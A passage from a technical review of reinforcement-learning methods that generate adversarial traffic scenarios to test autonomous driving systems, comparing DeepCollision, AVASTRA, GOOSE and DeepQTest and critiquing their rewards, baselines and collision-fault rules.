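The attackers reversed that ranking. Over 50,000 episodes against each network, with four different speed ranges, they caused 11,227 collisions with the imitation network and 16 with the reinforcement-learning one. In many of the collisions, the attacker sped up and slowed down until the follower was accelerating hard to close the gap, then braked as hard as it could. These collisions exposed a fault in the imitation network, which kept accelerating whenever its headway was above two seconds, even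 if the car ahead was already braking. Each attacker tended to settle on a single tactic, but attackers from different training runs found different ones, so repeating the training revealed more about the fault.

The scripted test lasted ten hours, or 120 five-minute episodes, whereas the attackers needed an average of 245 to 1,031 episodes, depending on the speed range, before their first collision with the imitation network. Kuutti and colleagues did not run a random lead car for the same length of time. Still, the attackers seem to have learned something, because in the speed range the networks had trained on, the first collision came after about 563 episodes on average, and roughly a quarter of the remaining episodes ended in a collision.

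Even with the attacker in front, the follower may not always have been able to stop. Road friction varied at random between 0.4 and 1.0, and at 0.4 a car can brake at only about 3.9 m/s². If the attacker could still brake at 6 m/s² on such a road, some collisions may have been unavoidable. Most were probably avoidable, because the reinforcement-learning network almost never crashed against attackers with the same limits.

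### An attacker that also has to drive well

In *Adversarial Testing with Reinforcement Learning*, Doreste, Biagiola and Tonella (2024) let the attacker change lanes but reward it for driving well. They use the two-lane HighwayEnv motorway and the five actions that *Dynasto* later used. The attacker observes the position and velocity of both cars. Once a second it picks an action, which the simulator turns into steering and throttle. The attacker starts in front, and the episode ends if the vehicle under test overtakes it, so it cannot learn to ram from behind.

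The vehicle under test is a DQN that earns reward for driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane, and loses reward for collisions. It trained behind a car controlled by the IDM, the car-following formula from the AST experiments. The attacker starts as a copy of this network, so it already knows how to drive. Each second it receives a driving score between 0 and 1, without the penalty for collisions, plus

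$$R_{\text{diff}} = \begin{cases} -\Delta v - 0.01 & \text{if it is pulling away} \\ -|\Delta u|/3 & \text{if the cars' sideways speeds differ} \\ 1/(1+d) & \text{if it is getting closer} \end{cases}$$

where $\Delta v$ and $\Delta u$ are the differences in forward and sideways speed and $d$ is the distance between the cars. A collision adds a bonus of about a tenth of the reward collected during the episode. The driving score is supposed to discourage attacks that the other car could not avoid.

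These formulas don't obviously favour crashing. An attacker that stayed just ahead of the car under test, in the right-hand lane at the top speed of 30 metres per second, would earn about 1 point a second for the full 30 seconds, far more than one that crashed after three seconds. The trained attackers crashed anyway, so either the program used a different reward from the printed one or a steep discount made later points count for almost nothing.

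Doreste and colleagues trained ten attackers for 2,000 episodes each, then tested each in ten runs of 2,000 episodes. On average, the attackers caused a collision in 95% of episodes, compared with 39% for a lead car that chose among the same five actions at random. Â12 was 1.00 for all ten attackers, meaning every run with an attacker produced more collisions than every run with the random car. Because this held for all ten, the result does not depend on one lucky training run.

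Even the random car produced crashes in 39% of episodes, although the same vehicle under test almost never crashed behind an IDM car. It had only ever followed a predictable leader, and erratic driving alone was enough to make it crash. A tester who needed only a few example crashes could have skipped training the other car, since 2,000 random episodes would contain nearly 800.

They did not check whether the collisions were avoidable. They report that the cars start between 0.5 and 2 metres apart, which would leave the follower no time to react if the attacker braked. But after further training, the same vehicle under test did not crash in any of its drives. That would be very surprising with so small a gap, so the reported distances may be in some other unit.

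### Retraining the car against its attacker

Doreste and colleagues froze the most successful attacker and resumed training the vehicle under test for another 2,000 episodes. They did this ten times, and none of the retrained cars crashed in testing.

This happens because the retrained car, according to the recorded speeds, slows to 20 metres per second, the lowest speed available, and stays there. The attacker cannot drive any slower, so the gap never closes. The tactic would fail on a real motorway if the car in front stopped. Doreste and colleagues acknowledge that driving this slowly may be too great a sacrifice and suggest reducing the penalty for collisions. They did not train a new attacker against the retrained car, which would have been the obvious way to test whether it had become safer in general or had only learned to deal with one opponent.

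*Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) follows the same sequence and also tests the retrained driver against the attackers it trained with. This kind of test can make the driver look better than it is. In experiments from *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025), which introduces a generator called SAGE, retrained drivers tended to do best against the generator they had trained with, and some did markedly worse against others.

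*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) provides a larger cross-test. Its method, ADV-0, keeps updating the attacker as the driver improves, so the driver cannot rely on a trick that beats one frozen opponent. The attacks start from recorded Waymo traffic and change the path of one vehicle. The table gives the share of drives that ended in a crash on 100 scenes kept out of training, averaged over six learning algorithms with five training runs each:

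| Driver trained on | Recorded traffic | CAT attacks | SAGE attacks | ADV-0 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 20.9% | 36.8% | 33.9% | 37.4% |
| Rule-based attacks | 20.1% | 31.1% | 31.2% | 33.1% |
| CAT attacks | 18.3% | 31.3% | 30.7% | 33.2% |
| ADV-0 attacks | 15.9% | 27.1% | 26.3% | 28.9% |

CAT is an earlier method that picks the path most likely to cross the driver's recent routes. The SAGE column is the fairest comparison because none of these drivers trained against SAGE. In that column, ADV-0 training cut crashes from 33.9% to 26.3%. It also reduced crashes in ordinary recorded traffic. Drivers trained against CAT crashed more often under CAT's attacks than drivers trained against ADV-0 did, so the advantage drivers had against their own training attacker in the SAGE experiments does not always hold. Even the best drivers crashed in more than a quarter of the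 attacks, though some of those crashes may have been unavoidable.

### GOOSE: giving the attacker a goal

In *GOOSE* (Ransiek, Plaum and colleagues, 2024), the learner plans the opposing vehicle's whole path before each simulation instead of controlling the vehicle during it. It then adjusts the path based on the resulting drive and runs the simulation again. Each reinforcement-learning step is therefore one complete ten-second drive, and an episode can contain up to 200 steps.

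The path is a smooth curve (a NURBS) whose shape depends on five control points. An action shifts each point forwards or backwards and sideways, and changes how strongly it pulls on the curve. The learner therefore adjusts 15 numbers instead of choosing controls for every tenth of a second, and doesn't have to learn to keep a car on the road.

The learner also receives a goal, which is a list of conditions for the finished scenario. Ransiek and colleagues took three situations from United Nations Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping:

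- **Braking:** the attacker starts 20 to 40 metres ahead in the same lane. The goal is to reduce the gap to zero with acceleration and braking of at most 8 m/s² and a steering angle of at most 0.7 radians (40 degrees).
- **Cut-in:** the attacker starts in the next lane. The same limits apply, and the angle between the cars at impact must be at most 0.5 radians (29 degrees), a condition meant to stop the attacker from steering into the side of the other car.
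- **Cut-out:** the attacker drives between the vehicle under test and a third car, then leaves the lane. The vehicle under test must hit the third car, and the attacker must stay at least 0.25 metres from both.

The reward is −1 after every drive until all the conditions hold, so a near miss gets the same reward as a hopeless attempt. GOOSE addresses this with hindsight experience replay. If the goal was a gap of zero and the drive ended with a gap of six metres, the program stores the attempt a second time as though six metres had been the goal. This gives the learner an example of success, and it gradually learns how changes in the path affect the gap.

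In training, GOOSE reached its goals faster and more consistently than two standard learning algorithms without this technique, one of which failed in all three situations. Ransiek and colleagues did not compare it with random changes to the path or with a genetic algorithm, a natural baseline for a method that edits whole scenarios. The IDM, which cannot steer, controlled the vehicle under test. A fixed path may also work less well against a system whose behaviour varies from drive to drive.

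GOOSE did poorly in the ADV-0 experiments. It caused crashes in 24.5% of scenes when IDM drove the car under test, compared with 19.0% for the unmodified traffic. When the driver was trained by reinforcement learning, GOOSE caused fewer crashes than the unmodified traffic, 13.9% against 16.8%. ADV-0 reached 45.8% and 40.7% with the same two drivers. However, the developers of ADV-0, a competing method, had adapted GOOSE to scenes it was not designed for. A simple rule-based attacker beat both methods, with 74.7% and 69.6%, so a high crash rate is not hard to achieve in these scenes.

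### Whose fault is the crash?

The main objection to attacker vehicles is that a crash with a reckless driver may reveal nothing about the system under test. In *SEAL*, Stoler, Navarro and colleagues (2024) describe earlier attackers that drive straight at the other car. Their attacker chooses among manoeuvres learned from simulated driving, such as cutting in or braking hard, and responds to the other car's movements.

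Doreste and colleagues cite findings that other vehicles' manoeuvres cause more than 80% of the accidents involving self-driving cars in California. An ADS should avoid such accidents where it can, so testers have little reason to discard a crash merely because the attacker drove badly, unless the ADS could not have avoided it.

Some studies instead assign fault by how the vehicles collide. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), a benchmark that follows the rules of an earlier benchmark, nuPlan, counts the vehicle under test as at fault if it drives into a stationary vehicle or one ahead of it, but not if it was standing still or another car hit it from behind. In a side collision, the vehicle under test is at fault only if it was changing lanes. The program treats it as changing lanes if it overlaps two lanes and drifts sideways by more than 0.3 metres. Any contact with a pedestrian or cyclist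 counts as its fault. AVASTRA, a generator that changes traffic and weather, has its own rules for excluding collisions.

Rules like these are quick to apply but do not account for whether the collision was avoidable. Under them, the vehicle under test is at fault even if it hits a car that has just cut in a metre ahead of it. It would also be at fault in the AST collision in which a pedestrian walked into the side of a slowing car. However, it is not at fault if it brakes sharply for no reason and the car behind hits it.

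A more direct method, used by Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, is to replay the attack with a different driver. They keep the attacker's path fixed and replace the vehicle under test with a model of a "careful and competent" driver based on Regulation 157. This reference driver follows the original route, reacts after 0.75 seconds and can brake at up to 6 m/s². If it avoids the collision, the system under test is at fault.

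The CARS paper applied this check to its own attacker and to three other generators in recorded city traffic. The reference driver avoided 88.7% of the 408 collisions that CARS caused, compared with 44.8% of SafeSim's, 21.1% of those from a rule-based interception method and 7.3% of STRIVE's. By this measure, more than nine in ten of STRIVE's collisions give engineers little to fix. SafeSim's figure is less certain because it comes from only about 29 collisions. CARS's published reward function has no term for fault. It rewards the attacker for approaching steadily and then hitting the other car, and a steady approach probably gives a competent driver time to brake.

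Whether the system under test was at fault also depends on the reference driver. For the same CARS collisions, a Japanese model of a competent driver avoided 79.7%, and a driver following the RSS rules avoided 97.1%. All three reference drivers avoided the same 73.8% of the collisions, and none of them avoided 2.2%. For the remaining 24%, the verdict depends on which reference driver is used.

Xiao and colleagues describe the 88.7% as a lower limit on the share of avoidable collisions, because their reference driver can only brake and a real driver might also swerve. This matters most where cars meet at an angle. On German roundabouts the share fell to 57.5%, and it is unclear how many of the remaining collisions a driver could have avoided by steering. The check does not cover pedestrians or cyclists.

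The replay can also overstate how well the reference driver avoids crashes. The attacker repeats its recorded path and cannot respond when the reference driver brakes, though a live attacker might brake too and still cause a crash. The replay's equations also never let the reference car regain the speed it loses by braking. Braking briefly early on could therefore make it reach the danger point late and miss the attacker without any skilful reaction, much as the retrained car in the motorway study stayed safe by driving slowly. The lower limit therefore applies only when the attacker follows its recorded path without reacting.

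The share of avoidable collisions also varies with the system under test. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) uses language models to generate crash scenarios in CARLA. By its own measure of avoidability, 39.8% of its collisions were avoidable when CARLA's built-in autopilot was the driver under test, and 84.1% were avoidable with a TransFuser-based driver in the same set-up. A driver that makes more mistakes will have more avoidable crashes, so a high share may reflect a weak driver rather than a good generator. Two generators can be compared on this measure only if they are tested against the same driver in the same traffic.

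## DeepCollision and AVASTRA: changing traffic, weather and time of day

A generator needs to control more of the scene than a single attacking car to test how a driving system handles situations such as a pedestrian stepping into the road in thick fog.

Cho and Behl (2020), in *Towards Automated Safety Coverage and Testing for Autonomous Vehicles with Reinforcement Learning*, gave a learner this kind of control over Apollo's surroundings in the LGSVL simulator. At each step, it could change the rain, fog, wetness and time of day, and the position and speed of one other vehicle. It received 100 points for a collision and the inverse of the time-to-collision for every other step. Cho and Behl computed time-to-collision as the distance between the two cars divided by the difference in their speeds.

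The learner turned the fog up to 100%. Apollo could no longer read the traffic light and stopped partway through its drive, which is arguably the right response. The reward did little to discourage this because Cho and Behl's formula gives a vehicle moving near a stationary car a short time-to-collision even if the vehicle is driving away.

In a second experiment, Cho and Behl let the learner control only the other vehicle's speed, at fixed points along a route, and allowed negative speeds. The learner reversed the other vehicle into Apollo once Apollo had come up behind it. Neither result is much evidence of how Apollo handles ordinary traffic, and both came from actions that a test designer would probably want to limit.

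### DeepCollision

*Learning Configurations of Operating Environment of Autonomous Vehicles to Maximize their Collisions* (Lu, Shi and colleagues, 2022) introduced DeepCollision, a DQN with a much longer list of possible changes. It tests Apollo, again in LGSVL, by adding vehicles and pedestrians around it or changing the weather and time of day. Its reward is based on the collision probability.

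According to the project's description of its code, which the software index Ecosyste.ms reproduces, DeepCollision has 52 commands for changing Apollo's surroundings and reading the state of the drive. That state consists of 12 numbers: three for the position of the vehicle under test, three for its orientation, and one each for its speed, the traffic signal, rain, fog, wetness and time of day.

None of these numbers describes another road user. If the generator has just put a lorry ahead of Apollo, the next state looks the same as it would on an empty road, apart from any change in Apollo's own movement. The process is therefore not strictly Markov, because the reward depends on things the state leaves out. The DQN can still learn that a pedestrian tends to cause a crash when Apollo comes round a certain bend at a certain speed, but this applies only to that bend on that map.

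A drive ends when Apollo reaches its destination or has been stuck for a set time. It continues after a collision, so a single drive can contain several collisions.

Lu, Shi and colleagues trained four models and compared them with a random generator and a greedy one, which takes whatever looks best for the next step and ignores the steps after it. DeepCollision was significantly better than both at generating collisions. The greedy baseline is useful because a learner that only matched it would have gained nothing from planning several steps ahead.

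They also recommend choosing the interval between actions to suit the structure of the road. The interval determines how much of an action's effect occurs before the generator receives the reward. A vehicle that appears 50 metres ahead may not affect Apollo for several seconds, and the delay depends on how fast Apollo can drive on that road.

Doreste and colleagues object that DeepCollision's learner centrally controls everything around the car, whereas real road users act independently. A central controller can arrange coincidences that ordinary traffic would rarely produce. DeepCollision takes only one action at a time, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Lu and colleagues later found DeepCollision's collision scenarios less realistic than those of its successor, DeepQTest.

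### Computing the collision probability

Nguyen, Vuong and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Critical Scenarios for Testing Automated Driving Systems*, adopt DeepCollision's method of calculating the collision probability for their own generator, AVASTRA. The calculation starts from a safety distance. For two vehicles in the same lane, this is

$$d_{\text{long}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{v_f^2}{a_f} - \frac{v_l^2}{a_l}\right) + d_{\min}$$

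where $v_f$ and $v_l$ are the speeds of the follower and the leader, $a_f$ and $a_l$ are their rates of braking, and $d_{\min}$ is a minimum gap. A vehicle that brakes steadily from speed $v$ travels $v^2/2a$ before it stops, so the first part of the formula is the extra distance that the follower needs. Nguyen and colleagues set the braking to 6 m/s² for every vehicle and the minimum gap to 5 metres.

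If the follower drives at 12 metres per second and the leader at 6, the follower needs 12 metres to stop and the leader needs 3. The safety distance is the 9-metre difference plus the 5-metre minimum gap, or 14 metres.

The score for an obstacle depends on how far its current distance $d$, measured in a straight line, falls short of the safety distance:

$$p = \frac{d_{\text{safe}} - d}{d_{\text{safe}}}$$

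An obstacle 7 metres away therefore scores $(14 - 7)/14 = 0.5$. One at 14 metres scores 0, and a score of 1 means a collision.

If the obstacle is in a different lane, the program uses a lateral safety distance instead:

$$d_{\text{lat}} = \frac{(v \sin\beta)^2}{a \sin\beta}$$

Here $v$ and $a$ are the speed and braking of the vehicle under test, and $\beta$ is the angle between its heading and the obstacle's lane. At 12 metres per second and an angle of 30 degrees, the lateral safety distance is 12 metres, so an obstacle 9.6 metres away scores 0.2.

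The program keeps the highest score in each direction and combines the two:

$$P = p_{\max} + (1 - p_{\max})\,p_{\min}$$

Values of 0.5 in the same lane and 0.2 in another give a total of $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.6$. The same rule gives the chance that at least one of two independent events happens, which may be why the total is misleadingly called a "probability".

Some dangerous situations get low scores. Nguyen and colleagues leave reaction time out of the safety distance because an ADS reacts almost instantly. If both cars travel at the same speed, their stopping distances cancel out and the safety distance is 5 metres, however fast they are going. Two cars 6 metres apart at 20 metres per second therefore score zero, although most drivers would consider that gap unsafe.

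When the leading car is much faster, the safety distance becomes negative, and the ratio as printed is above 1 even though the car is pulling away. The program presumably catches this case.

The lateral formula also ignores the obstacle's direction of travel. While the vehicle under test drives straight in its lane, $\beta$ is zero, and a lorry drifting over from the next lane adds nothing to the score until it has changed lanes. The generator therefore gets no early reward for setting up a cut-in, although cut-ins are among the situations it most needs to learn.

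### What AVASTRA adds

AVASTRA's state has 19 variables, and unlike DeepCollision's it includes the surrounding traffic:

| Part of the state | Variables |
|---|---|
| Surroundings (7) | weather, time of day, next traffic light, number of nearby obstacles, distance to the nearest obstacle, speed of the nearest obstacle, type of road |
| Localisation (2) | distance and angle between the position that Apollo calculates and its true position |
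| Perception (4) | largest error among nearby objects in position, direction of movement, size and velocity |
| Control (6) | throttle, steering rate, target steering angle, acceleration, braking, speed |

The simulator provides the true position of every object, so the program can compare it with Apollo's estimate. If Apollo misplaces a pedestrian by 2 metres and a parked car by 0.3 metres, the position error is the larger of the two, 2 metres. In principle, the generator can learn to send another vehicle into the scene when Apollo is already perceiving the scene badly.

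The drawback is that AVASTRA no longer treats the ADS as a black box. It needs the output of Apollo's localisation and perception modules, which a company might not share with an outside tester. Nguyen and colleagues leave out the output of the prediction and planning modules, reasoning that errors in them will show up in the control values.

Thirty of the 45 actions add a vehicle that drives ahead, overtakes, approaches from the opposite direction, crosses the road or changes lane. Thirteen set the weather or the time of day, and two add a pedestrian who crosses the road. The program draws vehicle speeds at random between 10 and 20 metres per second, within the road's speed limit, and pedestrians walk at up to 1.4 metres per second.

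AVASTRA calculates where to put obstacles so that they don't appear right in front of the car, or so far away that they may never come near it. The distance is the sum of a base value and allowances for the obstacle's size and speed. Nguyen and colleagues give 12 metres as an example of a "near" base value and 50 metres as a "far" one, with 3 metres more for a bus or a box truck.

The formula adjusts for the obstacle's speed but not for the speed of the vehicle under test. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² with no delay needs 12 metres to stop from 12 m/s and almost 19 metres from 15 m/s. A pedestrian 12 metres ahead could therefore be a fair test for a slow car but impossible for a faster one to pass, unless the other allowances make up the difference.

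The rules for light and weather are looser. Time of day must move from morning to noon to night, but each step lasts only six seconds, so a drive can go from morning to night in two steps. Nguyen and colleagues place no constraints on the weather, though they acknowledge that a very wet road without rain or fog would be unrealistic.

AVASTRA learns with a double DQN. An ordinary DQN takes the highest of several uncertain estimates, which tends to be too high. Suppose two actions are each worth 1, but the network puts them at 0.5 and 1.5. The DQN picks the second and uses 1.5 in its update. A double DQN picks the action with one network and takes its value from another:

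$$y = r + \gamma\,\hat{Q}\!\left(s',\, \arg\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right)$$

The second network has partly different errors, so it is less likely to overrate the same action. AVASTRA also trains more often on the steps where its estimates were furthest off.

The reward has three cases:

$$r = \begin{cases} R_{\text{col}} & \text{for a collision} \\ P & \text{if } 0.2 < P < 1 \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

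The number of collisions depended strongly on $R_{\text{col}}$. With a value of 1, AVASTRA caused 2.7 collisions on average, fewer than a random generator caused on any of the four test roads. With 7.5 it caused 13.4, and with 10 it caused 11.6. When the reward for a collision is 1, two near misses that score 0.6 each give a higher total, unless the discount is steep. The generator then gains little reward by turning a near miss into a crash, which probably explains the poor result.

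### Collisions on four roads

Nguyen and colleagues compared AVASTRA with DeepCollision and with random search on two roads in a San Francisco map and two in a map of Tartu, Estonia. Apollo 7.0 drove in LGSVL. They trained the models for 750 drives and tested each on 15 drives with five random seeds. The table gives the average number of collisions, followed by the time to first collision in seconds:

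| Road | Random search | DeepCollision | AVASTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: L-shaped residential junction, San Francisco | 3.2 / 30.2 s | 7.6 / 26.6 s | 12.0 / 30.9 s |
| 2: complex corner intersection, San Francisco | 5.4 / 43.3 s | 12.6 / 27.3 s | 18.9 / 15.8 s |
| 3: multi-lane urban crossroad, Tartu | 5.2 / 39.0 s | 5.4 / 7.1 s | 11.6 / 29.4 s |
| 4: curved boulevard, Tartu | 7.0 / 32.8 s | 10.4 / 20.9 s | 13.4 / 32.6 s |

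AVASTRA caused the most collisions on every road, from 29% more than DeepCollision on Road 4 to 115% more on Road 3. In this outside test, DeepCollision clearly beat random search on both San Francisco roads, beat it by a smaller margin on Road 4, and barely beat it on Road 3.

Nguyen and colleagues report neither a significance test nor the spread between seeds. A rough check is possible if their figures are averages over five sets of 15 drives, or 75 drives in all. On Road 4, AVASTRA then caused 67 collisions and DeepCollision 52. If each collision were an independent event, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five or six on Road 4, about one time in 30 on Road 1, and even less often on Roads 2 and 3. AVASTRA's lead is therefore probably real on Roads 1, 2 and 3 and doubtful on Road 4.

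Even this check is lenient, because collisions in the same drive are unlikely to be independent. The five seeds also seem to repeat only the testing, not the training. If so, a lucky training run could still account for some of the difference.

AVASTRA does much less well on the time to first collision. It was slower than DeepCollision on three of the four roads and took about as long as random search on Roads 1 and 4. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that it sometimes takes longer in simpler surroundings. DeepCollision's 7.1 seconds on Road 3 is barely longer than one six-second step, so the first action must often have been enough to cause a collision. Yet DeepCollision caused hardly more collisions there than random search. Drives without a collision are left out of this average, so DeepCollision may have found one quick way to cause a collision that worked in only some drives.

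#### Why the layout of the road mattered

Both learned generators caused the most collisions on Road 2 and the fewest on Road 3. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the roads' layouts. Road 2 has a sharp turn close to a building, which blocks Apollo's view and leaves it little time to adjust its steering and speed. Road 3 is wide, with clear separators and few tight turns.

Road 2 seems more likely to have a weak spot, such as the blind corner, than to be simply harder for Apollo. An obstacle there may cause a crash only if it appears at the right moment, which a learner can find and return to on every drive but a random generator seldom finds. If Road 2 were simply harder, random search should also have caused many collisions there, but it caused about the same number on Roads 2 and 3 and the most on Road 4.

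The road layout can also make an action useless. In one drive on Road 2, Apollo was about to turn at a junction, and AVASTRA added an oncoming vehicle in the next lane. A raised median separated the two lanes, so a collision was very unlikely. AVASTRA's state includes the type of road but not lane boundaries or medians, so it could not take the median into account when choosing the action.

A crash on Road 1 was more informative. Apollo was following a red box truck towards a stop sign at high speed. AVASTRA added a green truck in the lane to the left, and the green truck moved into Apollo's lane. Both trucks stopped at a red light. Apollo failed to recognise that the green truck was there and had stopped, so it braked too late and hit the truck. An engineer could look for the cause in the perception software.

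#### Which collisions count

If Apollo keeps pushing against the same obstacle in the same place, Nguyen and colleagues count only the first contact. They also exclude collisions that the ADS could not have avoided, which they call subjective collisions. These include collisions with an obstacle that suddenly appears inside the car's safety zone, and any collision in which another vehicle or a pedestrian runs into the side or back of the car.

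These rules remove many useless crashes, such as those in which a pedestrian walks into a car that is already slowing down. They probably also remove some useful ones. A careful driver can often avoid a side collision by braking for a car that has started to merge, so not all such collisions are unavoidable.

Nguyen and colleagues say they analysed the scenarios carefully to exclude unavoidable collisions, which suggests that some of the decisions were a matter of judgement. The main comparison does not show how many collisions were excluded for each method. DeepCollision may have had more excluded because it has no placement rule like AVASTRA's. If so, AVASTRA's lead is partly due to a higher proportion of avoidable collisions rather than a higher total, which is still an advantage for a tester.

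### Which parts of AVASTRA made the difference

To see which actions mattered, Nguyen and colleagues removed one group at a time:

| Actions available | Collisions | Time to first collision |
|---|---|---|
| All 45 | 20.2 | 29.0 s |
| Without weather and time of day | 19.0 | 24.6 s |
| Without pedestrians | 14.4 | 24.4 s |
| Without vehicles | 21.0 | 14.4 s |

Removing the actions that change weather and time of day reduced collisions by only 1.2, or 6%. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the drop to Apollo's perception, which works better when conditions stay the same. This explanation is plausible, but the drop is too small to support it. The full set of actions caused 20.2 collisions in this test and at most 18.9 in the main comparison, so two tests of what should be the same generator differ by at least 1.3 collisions, which is more than the drop itself.

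Removing pedestrians had a much larger effect, reducing the number of collisions by 29%, although they account for only two of the 45 actions. The 30 vehicle actions did not increase the total. Nguyen and colleagues still recommend the full set of actions, because a generator without vehicles can find only crashes with pedestrians.

This result also affects how to interpret the comparison with random search. A generator that picks evenly from 45 actions adds a pedestrian about once every 22 steps, or less than once every two minutes of driving. A learner could do much better just by discovering that adding pedestrians works and doing it more often. Nguyen and colleagues could have checked this with a generator that adds a pedestrian at every step, or a random one that does so a third of the time, but they tested neither. Without such a baseline, it is hard to say how much of AVASTRA's advantage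 comes from reacting to the state of the drive.

The placement rule had the largest effect of all. In a version without it, AVASTRA drew the distance to each new obstacle at random:

| Version of AVASTRA | Collisions | Unavoidable collisions | Time to first collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| With placement rule | 18.9 | 2.2 | 15.8 s |
| Without placement rule | 9.0 | 4.4 | 17.5 s |

This test was presumably run on Road 2, since the results with the rule match those for that road. If the first column excludes unavoidable collisions, as the counting rules require, they made up about 10% of all crashes with the rule and 33% without it.

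On Road 2, DeepCollision caused 12.6 collisions, more than AVASTRA did without its placement rule. AVASTRA's richer state and double DQN were therefore not enough to beat DeepCollision there. It also needed the rule, a formula that its designers worked out by hand through trial and error. The comparison isn't exact, because the random distances AVASTRA used without the rule may be worse than the distances DeepCollision uses.

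#### Seeing inside the driving system

Nguyen and colleagues also trained versions whose state included only the surroundings or only Apollo's internal values. The full state led to between 15% and 65% more collisions than these partial versions. The surroundings-only version beat the internal-only version by 41% on Road 1, but the internal-only version was ahead by 23% on Road 3.

They attribute the reversal to the roads, saying that the surroundings cause most of the trouble on a winding road, while errors inside Apollo matter more on an open one. But the difference on Road 3 was fewer than two collisions, which could easily be chance.

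Based on these percentages, the version of AVASTRA that saw only the surroundings caused about 10 collisions on Road 1 and 8 on Road 3, compared with 7.6 and 5.4 for DeepCollision. A tester without access to the internals of an ADS could therefore still get much of AVASTRA's advantage over DeepCollision, at least on these two roads.

#### The interval between actions

AVASTRA's results support the advice of Lu, Shi and colleagues to choose the interval between actions carefully. AVASTRA caused 11.8 collisions with a six-second interval, about 7 with eight seconds, and only a little more than 1 with four seconds.

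Nguyen and colleagues argue that with four seconds between actions, the surroundings change too often for the generator to connect an action with its effect, while with eight seconds, feedback comes too late. The placement distances could be part of the reason. A pedestrian who appears 50 metres ahead of a car travelling at 10 metres per second is still 10 metres away after four seconds, so the reward for the collision goes to the next action.

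A more mundane cause may also be that AVASTRA can end a drive if the car has not moved forward for three to five steps in a row. That takes 12 to 20 seconds with four-second steps and 24 to 40 seconds with eight-second steps, so a wait at a red light could end a drive early with the shorter steps but not with the longer ones.

Because the results are sensitive to this interval, DeepCollision might have come closer to AVASTRA in the main comparison with settings tuned for it. Nguyen and colleagues used a default interval of six seconds and tried several values of the interval, the collision reward and the exploration rate for AVASTRA. They describe no such tuning for DeepCollision, although its designers had advised adapting the interval to the road.

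### Training on other roads

All these results come from one version of Apollo in one simulator. In *Proximal Policy Optimization–Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Test Case Generation*, Arthanari, Dharmadurai and colleagues (2025) report a 38% improvement over random and rule-based testing in CARLA. However, they don't name a driving system under test, and their learner makes lane-change decisions for the car it is meant to test.

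Nguyen and colleagues also tested how well AVASTRA works on an unfamiliar road. They ran three versions of it on Road 4. The version trained only on Road 4 caused 13.4 collisions, and the version trained on all four roads caused 14.7. The version trained only on the other three roads caused fewer than 5.

Random search, which needs no training, caused 7.0 collisions on Road 4, more than the generator trained on other roads. That training seems to have made the generator less effective on Road 4, even though AVASTRA's state, unlike DeepCollision's, contains no map coordinates that would tie it to one place.

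A tester would therefore have to train AVASTRA again for each road, which takes 750 drives. Random search would find about 350 collisions in that many drives on Road 4. If collisions during training did not count, AVASTRA would need roughly 820 more drives on Road 4 to catch up with a random generator that had been running the whole time, and about 300 on Road 2, where its lead is larger. The true figures are lower because AVASTRA also causes collisions while it trains. Still, a tester who plans only a few dozen drives on each road would probably find more collisions with random search in the same total time.

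## DeepQTest: three rewards on four roads in four kinds of weather

DeepCollision's learner received no information about other road users, and it could fill a clear street with fog or place a truck right beside the car. Lu and colleagues, all four of whom had worked on DeepCollision, tried to fix both problems in DeepQTest, which came out a year before AVASTRA. They gave the learner camera and lidar data, took the weather out of its control and limited where new objects may appear. The system under test is again Apollo, in version 5.0, driving on LGSVL's map of San Francisco.

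### What the learner sees and controls

The learner's state has three parts: a front camera image shrunk to 160 by 376 pixels, a view from above built from the lidar data, and measurements of the car's own motion. The view from above covers 30 by 30 metres in a grid of 300 by 300 cells. A neural network processes the three parts separately, then combines them, and it retains information from one step to the next.

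This input lets the learner distinguish a road with a truck ahead from an empty one. DeepQTest also needs less access to Apollo than AVASTRA does, because its data come from the simulated sensors and the car's motion, not from Apollo's internal modules. Lu and colleagues did not train a version without the camera and lidar, so it is unknown how much the richer input helps.

The 142 actions cover pedestrians, traffic vehicles, traffic cones, traffic lights and road damage. The simulation runs for three seconds after each action. AVASTRA caused hardly any collisions when the interval was four seconds, so the best interval seems to depend on the generator.

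A new pedestrian, cone or car must appear at least 8 metres from the vehicle under test and from every other object. The minimum is 10 metres for a school bus or box truck. Lu and colleagues started from a published safety distance of 5 metres and added a margin for the size of the objects and the simulator's imprecision.

This rule does not ensure that collisions are avoidable. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² can stop within 8 metres only if its speed is below about 9.8 m/s (35 km/h). The study does not separate avoidable collisions from unavoidable ones. The rule also allows a pedestrian to appear suddenly 8 metres ahead of the car, which is not very realistic.

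### Replaying recorded weather

Before a drive, the tester chooses a date and a time. DeepQTest looks up San Francisco's weather for then in OpenWeather, an online database, and sets LGSVL's cloud, rain, fog and wetness to match. The learner cannot change these settings, so it cannot turn up the fog until Apollo stops, as Cho and Behl's learner did. It also cannot discover which weather is dangerous, so the tester has to guess that in advance.

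Lu and colleagues chose two dates, 7 August 2021 for heavy rain and 24 July 2021 for clear sky, and used 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. on each. They did not choose any of these four settings for fog.

The simulated conditions match the real city less closely than the word "replay" suggests. On both dates the sun is still up in San Francisco at 8 p.m., so a driver there would not have seen a dark street at that hour. The paper's example weather lookup also converts 8 p.m. on 7 August into a timestamp for 8 p.m. in China, which is 5 a.m. in San Francisco. If the experiments used the same conversion, the rain came from the wrong hour. These errors probably had little effect on the number of crashes, but they weaken the claim to realism.

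In practice, the weather was also nearly constant. Lu and colleagues derived limits from OpenWeather that keep changes in rain intensity below 20 percentage points an hour, or about a tenth of a point in a 20-second drive. Most of DeepQTest's drives were not much longer than that, so a fixed rain setting would have given almost the same test.

### Three rewards

Lu and colleagues trained separate generators with three different rewards. The reward based on time-to-collision is

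$$r = \begin{cases} -\ln\dfrac{n(\text{TTC})}{n(7)} & \text{if } 0 < \text{TTC} \le 7 \text{ seconds} \\ -1 & \text{if TTC is longer} \end{cases}$$

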